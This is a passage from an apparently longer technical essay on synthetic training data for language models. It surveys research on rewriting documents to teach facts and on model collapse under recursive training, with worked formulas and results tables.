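The largest study of rewriting is *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), which accompanies Hugging Face's *Synthetic Data Playbook*. The researchers generated more than a trillion tokens, varying the prompt, the source pages and the rewriting model. Structured formats such as tables, maths problems, lists of common questions and tutorials worked best. Rewriting models with more than 1 billion weights produced no better training text than 1-billion-weight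 models. When the source page supplies the facts, the rewriting model needs much less knowledge than a teacher model that generates text without a source.

### Studying a small set of documents

Other researchers have used restatement to teach a pretrained model the contents of particular documents. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) starts with 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. Its method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in a document, then explain, with the document in the prompt, how each pair or group of three is related. For the Kelder Point passage, one text might relate Ada Morrow to the automatic beacon, and another might relate the harbour board to the reef.

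EntiGraph expanded the corpus 350-fold, to 455 million tokens. After training on the expanded corpus, Llama 3 8B answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions about the documents correctly without access to them, up from 39.5%. GPT-4, the teacher model, scored 51.3% without the documents, so Llama can't have improved only by copying what GPT-4 already knew. Training on the original documents made Llama slightly worse, and training on simple paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph.

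Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a model in which knowledge consists of links between things. If a document links A with B and B with C, a generated text can state the link between A and C. After t generated texts, the share of links that the student knows is approximately

p + C · (1 − Σₖ μₖ · (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

where p is the share that the documents state directly and C is the further share that a reader could deduce. The deducible links fall into groups, μₖ is the proportion of them in group k, and aₖ is the chance that any one text states a given link in that group. If that chance is 1%, the student has a 63% chance of seeing the link after 100 texts and 99% after 460. The formula fits the measured accuracy well. But it assumes that the student remembers a link after seeing it once, so it explains why new connections help and not why a student needs to see the same fact many times.

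In Active Reading, the model chooses how to study. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, have a model propose strategies for a document, such as drawing up a timeline, inventing an analogy or quizzing itself, and then write a text using each one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 obscure questions, generating about 4 billion words with each method:

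| Training text | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| The articles themselves, repeated | 15.9 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 |
| Active Reading, general strategies | 63.3 |
| Active Reading, strategies for a trivia test | 66.3 |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 65.9 |

With enough text from each method, most of the answers appeared somewhere in the training data. The generated questions covered slightly more of them than Active Reading did, so missing facts don't explain the differences between the methods. Lin, Berges and colleagues suspect that variety explains them, because Active Reading's texts shared fewer phrases with one another, but they didn't vary this separately.

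*It's All Training* criticises EntiGraph and Active Reading for not checking whether new claims agree with the source, which would let the teacher's hallucinations reach the student. The risk is real, particularly for EntiGraph, which prompts GPT-4 Turbo for relationships that the document may not state. But when Yang and colleagues checked some of the generated text against a few of the books, they found no false statements. SYNTH's own pipeline, as described, doesn't compare answers with their passages either. It relies on the second auxiliary model to follow the passage, much as EntiGraph relies on GPT-4 Turbo.

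### Changing the form without repeating the facts

SYNTH both restates facts and presents them as dialogues, so we can't tell from it how much each contributes. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) comes closer to isolating the dialogue form. Its authors turned about 18 million real user queries into templates with blanks, such as a request to compare one thing with another. A search program finds templates that suit a web document, and a small model fills in the blanks and selects an answer. At least 80% of each answer has to come word for word from the document, which leaves the model little room to add errors.

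For each document, they kept only as many questions and answers as would fit in its original length, about three. Each fact therefore appeared roughly once, if at all. After training on 300 billion tokens, a model with 1.8 billion weights scored 33.0% on MixEval, a mix of academic questions. Models trained on the same number of tokens scored 24.0% with the original documents, 22.8% with WRAP's rewritten ones and 27.1% with another set of generated questions and answers.

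The dialogue form seems to help even without extra restatement, though part of the gain may come from practice at answering in the way the test requires. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a model with ordinary pretraining would probably predict raw text better.

### Why many restatements may work

A fine-tuning set such as RefGPT-Fact might contain the Kelder Point lighthouse's opening date in a single dialogue. The student can then reduce its loss by memorising that one sentence, which won't necessarily help when a user asks in other words. If the corpus gives the date in a hundred different contexts c₁ to c₁₀₀, the loss for the year is

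−Σᵢ log p(1874 | cᵢ)

and the student can lower the whole sum most easily by connecting the lighthouse with 1874, however the question is phrased. Varied texts also state facts in both directions. That matters because models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Yang and colleagues put the number of varied statements that a model needs at hundreds to thousands per fact.

Restating facts during pretraining may also avoid some of the harm that unknown facts cause in fine-tuning, because the student trains on other material at the same time. Lin, Berges and colleagues found that, at the low learning rate usual for fine-tuning, their method worked less well as they added Wikipedia articles. Raising the learning rate and mixing in much more web text restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the student took the same number of training steps on the articles it was tested on. They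 don't know why the web text helped.

Applying the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles produced a trillion tokens. After four passes through this text, the resulting model, with 8 billion weights, correctly answered 23.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, up from 7.3%. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights scored 17.1%.

Much of this explanation is still untested for training from scratch. SYNTH generated 100 examples from each segment, and no one has reported a version with 10 or 1,000, or with 100 near-identical examples instead of varied ones. There is also no version in which the same auxiliary models wrote the examples without the passages, which would be the most direct test of whether a reference text makes the student more accurate.

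The number of errors in SYNTH is also unknown. Its developers had two classifiers rate the text for qualities such as educational value, but they don't report how many of its answers are false or unsupported. A wrong date in a Wikipedia article could be repeated consistently in dozens of training examples, and the student model would probably learn it as well as it would a correct date.

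## Recursive training: what happens when models keep learning from models

In most of the experiments so far, data passed from one teacher to one student. A chain forms when the student's output trains another model, whose output trains a third. SYNTH involves a short chain, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the samples that trained the auxiliary models, which wrote the corpus. In a longer chain, each model can lose information that the previous one had and add new mistakes.

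*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) called this decline model collapse and distinguished two phases. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

### How rare facts disappear

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 statements in human text gives the opening date of the Kelder Point lighthouse, and that each model in a chain trains on 10,000 statements sampled from its predecessor. The chance that a sample leaves out the date is

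(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

If the next model reproduces the frequencies in its sample exactly, it gives the date a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. If the date does appear, each mention leaves one mention in the next sample on average, but sometimes none. The chance xₜ that the date has vanished by generation t is therefore roughly

xₜ = e^(−(1 − xₜ₋₁)), starting from x₀ = 0

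This means that 53% of such facts are lost after two generations and 84% after ten. Their average frequency doesn't change, so the 16% that survive appear about six times as often as they should. A fact that is ten times as common has only a 0.005% chance of missing the first sample, but an 18% chance of being gone after ten generations. Shumailov and colleagues show that if this process continues long enough, only one statement remains.

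Real language models do more than count statements, and they can give some probability to a date that isn't in their training data. But nothing in the remaining text would make 1874 more likely than many other years, so the model could only guess, as with the arbitrary facts that Kalai and Vempala analysed.

Variety can also shrink without any single item vanishing. Suppose a researcher fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to n numbers, draws n new numbers from it, fits another Gaussian to those, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

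s² = (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the sample's own average. The numbers lie slightly closer to x̄ than to the true average, so the expected value of s² is only (1 − 1/n) times the true variance. After t generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ times the original. With 100 numbers per generation, 37% remains after 100 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1, because random errors multiply. If one generation halves the variance and another raises it by half, 75% remains. With 100 numbers per generation, a typical chain keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average variance at its original level.

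The speed of collapse depends largely on sample size. With a million numbers per generation, 100 generations would remove 0.01% of the expected variance in the maximum-likelihood case. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise conclude that simple models trained on many samples take a long time to forget. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves for Gaussians and linear regression that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or earlier data stay in the training set. For example, if the sample starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the expected variance falls by a total of about 2%, however long the chain.

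### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested a chain of language models using OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued the chain for nine generations.

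To measure the damage, they calculated each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real data.

When later generations trained only on generated text, performance fell by "20 to 28 perplexity points". The paper's chart runs to about 60, so this seems to mean that perplexity rose by that much, to between 54 and 62. Even the worst of these models therefore predicted Wikipedia text better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning.

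In a second set of runs, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Performance declined only slightly, with perplexity apparently staying below about 42. These models trained for ten passes through their data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

The text got much worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century". The fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition didn't help, and perplexity roughly doubled.

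Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made the decline faster. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling one at random, so it tends to discard rare wording at every step, in addition to whatever a finite sample leaves out.

### Repetition from a reused random seed

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found another cause of rapid collapse in the software that generates the text. A program called vLLM gives each candidate token v a random number q_v and picks the token with the largest p_v/q_v, where p_v is the model's probability for it. A seed determines the random numbers, so if a researcher sets a single seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same positions.

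A token with probability p and random number x then wins with probability

exp(−x · (1 − p)/p)

If p is 0.1 and x happens to be 0.01, the token is chosen about 91% of the time instead of 10%. The next model trains on these texts and learns to give the token a higher probability, say 0.5. If the researcher uses the same seed again, the token is chosen 99% of the time.

Liu and Han trained StableLM-2-1.6B for three generations, each time on 2,100 of its own texts. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15% when they used the same seed throughout. It ended at about 95% when they changed the seed every generation, and stayed above 99% when they used a separate seed for each text.

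Recursive training still did harm without the repeated seed. Five of the eight models Liu and Han tested drifted slowly, which is consistent with the theory. The other three became incoherent within three generations, but their word sequences remained varied, so measuring only variety would have missed the problem. Liu and Han also found signs of the seed problem in the published data of a peer-reviewed collapse experiment with Gemma-2-27B. The seed problem probably doesn't explain the result in *Nature*, because beam search normally involves no random draws.

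### Replacing the data or keeping it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) challenges the assumption that each generation of models is trained only on the newest data. In linear regression, replacing the old data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while adding the new data to the old keeps the error below about 1.64 (π²/6) times that of the first model.

The same pattern is easier to derive for a model that estimates an average. The first model calculates it from n real values with variance σ². Each later generation draws n new values around the latest estimate, m̂ₜ₋₁, and their average misses that estimate by a random error εₜ with variance σ²/n. If the new batch replaces the old data,

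m̂ₜ = m̂ₜ₋₁ + εₜ, and the expected squared error is t · σ²/n

If the batches accumulate, the new one is only one of t batches, so its error counts for 1/t:

m̂ₜ = m̂ₜ₋₁ + εₜ/t, and the expected squared error is (σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

That sum approaches π²/6. A third option is to replace the data but make a share α of each batch fresh real values. The error then approaches 1/(1 − (1 − α)²) times σ²/n. This table gives the errors for all these options as multiples of the first model's error:

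| Training data in each generation | After 10 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 10 | No limit |
| 90% previous model's output, 10% fresh real data | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| The original data and all output so far | 1.5 | 1.64 |
| Only the original data | 1 | 1 |

Keeping the data makes a large difference, but the generated values never improve the estimate, because they contain no information about the true average that wasn't already in the original sample. A model trained only on the original data would be more accurate than one that also trained on everything its predecessors wrote. To gain from generated data, a developer has to add information from somewhere else, such as a document, a stronger teacher or a reliable check.

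Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). As Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, summarise it, even 1% generated data can prevent a model from improving as its training set grows. A simplified version of the argument assumes that the teacher's values are off by a fixed amount b and make up a share p of the training data. The expected squared error is then roughly

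(p · b)² + σ²/n

With p at 1%, and b and σ both equal to 1, the error is 0.0002 for 10,000 examples and about 0.0001 for a million. Without the generated data, the errors would be 0.0001 and 0.000001. The contamination therefore doubles the error for the smaller dataset and makes it about 100 times as large for the bigger one.

These conclusions are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Shumailov and colleagues assume that developers discard most or all of the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* assumes that they keep it, and examines whether the error grows without limit. Dohmatob and colleagues compare a contaminated dataset with a clean one of the same size, and the teacher in their setting doesn't improve as the dataset grows. Keeping the original data can therefore stop the error from growing without limit, but the model can still be worse than one trained on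 clean data.

The many definitions of "model collapse" add to the confusion. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) identified eight. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* separates four phenomena: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and artifacts that grow stronger. A chain can show one of these without the others, so a claim to have prevented collapse means little without the definition and measurement used.

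Another important choice is whether each new model starts from its predecessor's weights or from a fixed base model. In *SIGMA* (2026), every generation restarted from the same base, so changes passed from one generation to the next only through the text. Over 50 generations, the generated texts became steadily but only mildly more alike by the paper's measures. A base model's weights retain much of what it learned from human text, so restarting from them works somewhat like keeping real data.

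### Fluent text and wrong answers

Keisha and colleagues tested whether a model still answers factual questions correctly after recursive training, which can't be determined from perplexity and variety. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model. In each generation, the model continued 64-token passages from WikiText-2, and the next model trained on text that was 25%, 50% or 100% generated. They then asked the model 100 questions in each of five school or general-knowledge subjects.

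They describe three stages. At first, the model answers reliably. It then starts giving wrong answers in the right format and with high confidence. Finally, it stops following instructions, and its accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. With 25% generated text, the second stage began late in the chain of roughly 14 generations. With 50%, it began around the middle, and with 100%, it began early and led to the third stage.

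One question, based on a passage about Hernán Cortés, was why the Spanish came to America. In the chain with 25% generated text, the fourth generation correctly answered that they wanted to expand Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.945. The sixth answered that they were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936. A filter based on the model's confidence would have accepted both answers.

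However, the same example gives reason to doubt the data. The paper lists a correct initial answer for two chains and a wrong one for the third, although every chain should begin with the same unmodified model.

A more serious limitation is that Keisha and colleagues report no chain with 0% generated text. Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning can disrupt a model's recall of old facts even when every training statement is true, so some of the lost accuracy may come from repeated training on short pieces of Wikipedia. The differences between the 25%, 50% and 100% chains do suggest that generated text made the loss worse. The models also weren't trained on false answers to the test questions, so the experiment measures how well old knowledge survives, not how errors pass from one dataset to the next.

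The subject of the training text also mattered. On questions about world religions, a chain trained on related Wikipedia passages lost about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy per generation, compared with 0.84 for a chain trained on general passages. Over 14 generations, those rates would add up to losses of less than 1 point and almost 12 points. Relevant text may have helped preserve the model's knowledge of the subject, but the study covers only one subject and one small model.

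### Instruction data in a chain

In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied chains of models in which each model writes new questions for the next. They found that strong skills tended to improve while weak ones improved little or declined. For example, when Llama 3 8B was trained on generated school maths problems, it got better at questions about money and worse at algebra and scheduling.

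A plausible reason is that a model that chooses its own questions will often choose kinds it can already answer, so each new dataset has less practice in the skills it lacks. But the evidence for the pattern is indirect. Luo and colleagues had a language model label the skills that each question requires. They then assumed that the student answers correctly 90% of the time if it has mastered all of those skills and 10% of the time otherwise, and calculated the probability that it had mastered each skill.

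Under these assumptions, each correct answer to a question that needs only one skill multiplies the odds of mastery by 9, and each wrong answer divides them by 9. If the odds start at 1 to 1, a student that gets 51 of 100 such questions right has a 99% probability of mastery, while one that gets 49 right has a 1% probability. The method can therefore turn a tiny change in accuracy into an apparent gain or loss of a whole skill. Luo and colleagues call the scores a heuristic for guiding generation, not calibrated measurements.

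Their own method, KITE, steers the model toward its weaknesses. In each round:

1. The model writes 2,000 candidate questions about skills in which it scored poorly. To make the wording less predictable, a program multiplies each token's probability by its rank to the power 0.75 and rescales the results, so less likely tokens appear more often.
2. The model answers each question ten times. The program selects 500 questions on which the answers disagree moderately, since complete agreement suggests that a question has little to teach and wide disagreement suggests that it is too hard.
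3. A stronger outside model, GPT-5 mini, checks the answers and corrects them where necessary.
4. A new copy of the same base model trains on the original human data and all the questions so far.

The table shows average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and reasoning after five rounds. The Self-Instruct students also trained on generated questions with answers that GPT-5 mini had checked.

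| Model | Before training (%) | Human data only (%) | Human data and Self-Instruct (%) | Human data and KITE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

No model collapsed, but every student did slightly worse with the Self-Instruct questions than with human data alone. KITE improved on human data alone for every model, but by less than a percentage point. In a longer run with Llama 3.2 3B, scores kept rising for nine generations, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

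These chains aren't fully closed, because GPT-5 mini corrects the models' answers. Luo and colleagues argue that the corrections can't explain KITE's advantage, because the Self-Instruct students received them too. That rules out the mere presence of corrections as an explanation. But KITE picks questions on which the model is unsure, so GPT-5 mini probably corrected more answers for KITE's students and passed on more of its knowledge to them. The experiment would need a version without corrections to show how much the models improved by themselves.

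### What checking can add

Checking the data can supply the outside information that a closed chain lacks. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that selecting data with a verifier can prevent collapse. The verifier doesn't have to be perfect. Sheen and Zhou (2026) write in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that Feng and colleagues worked out when a classifier can still reach the best possible accuracy, given how often the verifier accepts correct and incorrect labels.

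Sheen and Zhou analyse linear regression with a verifier that has access to the true values. A model generates answers with added random noise of size σ, and the verifier accepts only those within δ of the true value. Refitting all the model's weights to enough accepted answers multiplies the squared error it inherits by roughly (δ/σ)⁴, ignoring constants. If δ is half of σ, that factor is 1/16, and further rounds can reduce the inherited error again.

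Adding noise helps because some answers are then closer to the truth than the model's best guess, and the verifier keeps those. With too little noise, the model mostly repeats its best guess, so the verifier tends to keep questions the model could already answer well. A stricter verifier doesn't always help, because it keeps fewer examples, and when only some of the weights can change, making it too strict can increase the error.

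Most prose has no verifier that knows the truth. In the FACTS comparison, the two judges caught an average of 58% of the unsupported answers. Suppose each generation makes 2% of its statements false and passes on any earlier errors. Without checking, about 18% of statements would be false after ten generations. If a judge catches a random 58% of all errors in each generation, the share settles at about 1.4%. But if the judge always misses the same 42% of mistakes, those keep accumulating, and about 8% of statements are false after ten generations. (This calculation ignores the true statements that the judge removes.)

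The second case is more likely when the judge and the teacher share misconceptions. Running the same judge again wouldn't help, but a reference text or a judge with different knowledge might.

Guo and colleagues tested filtering in practice by training LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B on their own text for ten generations. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the 70% of passages that a larger model, LLaMA-2 13B, judged best on tasks such as question answering and summarising prevented the later decline, but keeping a random 70% didn't. This filter also relied on help from outside the chain, and the score measured the structure of the language, not its truth.

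### Reference texts in a chain

Grounded generation supplies outside information in every round of training. If one set of dialogues leaves out the Kelder Point lighthouse's opening date, the next teacher can still find it in the passage. The date no longer has to appear in every model's output to be passed on, so the calculation that it would disappear 84% of the time doesn't apply.

Misreadings also needn't accumulate. If every teacher reads the original passage and gets 2% of its statements wrong, each new dataset has an error rate of about 2%. If each teacher instead uses its predecessor's text as the reference, about 18% of statements are wrong after ten generations. A developer could cause this unintentionally by collecting a web page that an earlier model wrote and using it as a reference.

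The document doesn't control what the user asks about it, though. Suppose the first teacher writes many questions about when the lighthouse opened and few about what fuel its lamp burned. A student trained on those dialogues may favor the same questions when it becomes the next teacher. The answers could remain true while facts about the fuel gradually disappear from the data. The wording could also become less varied. SYNTH's randomly drawn constraints should limit this narrowing, because a program, not the previous model, chooses the type of question and user.

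None of these recursive experiments gave the models reference texts to base factual answers on, so these effects of grounding are predictions. A useful experiment would run one chain with the original documents, another with documents that earlier models rewrote, and a third with no documents. It would have to measure both which facts appear in the dialogues and whether the answers are true.

### How real training differs

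Developers rarely train a model only on its predecessor's output. They usually keep older human text, add new documents, filter the results and choose a teacher stronger than the student. The teacher and student often have different base models, which should also limit subliminal learning. Real datasets are far larger than the few thousand passages in most of these experiments, so sampling should remove rare facts more slowly.

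Other differences could make the problem worse. Many developers use the same few teacher models, so their datasets may share the same omissions and mistakes. A model's output can also be less varied than human writing even before recursive training begins. Luo and colleagues found that passages generated by Llama 3 8B were more concentrated among predictable text than human passages, at both a low and a high sampling temperature.

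Developers often can't tell which text on the web was written by a model, so it is hard to keep the share of human text at a chosen level. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) propose a test for whole collections of documents. It measures the variety of vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how closely several small language models agree on how predictable the text is. A score far from that of older human text suggests the collection contains generated material.

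Finding generated text in a dataset doesn't establish that removing it will help. In a small fine-tuning experiment, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they mixed in generated text. Removing more documents than had been generated also risked discarding useful human-written ones. The generated text came from a single step or from handwritten templates, so the experiment doesn't test the effects of a long chain of models learning from models.

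Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, study what a model can achieve when its own output returns to its training data unlabelled. In their mathematical game, a generator sees valid examples from an unknown language, and an opponent can mix in anything the generator has previously written, including its mistakes. The generator must eventually write only new, valid examples. If a fixed number of examples is enough for every possible language without the opponent's interference, the same number is enough with it. But if the number needed may depend on the language, the opponent can sometimes make success impossible. The successful methods resemble data cleaning and watermarking. The results concern what is possible in principle and don't predict any real model's error rate.

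Shumailov and colleagues suggest that developers who collected web text before language models became common may have a lasting advantage. The text in such an archive is fairly certain to be written by humans, but it goes out of date. A collection from 2020 could include the year the Kelder Point lighthouse opened, but not a later change to its museum's opening hours.
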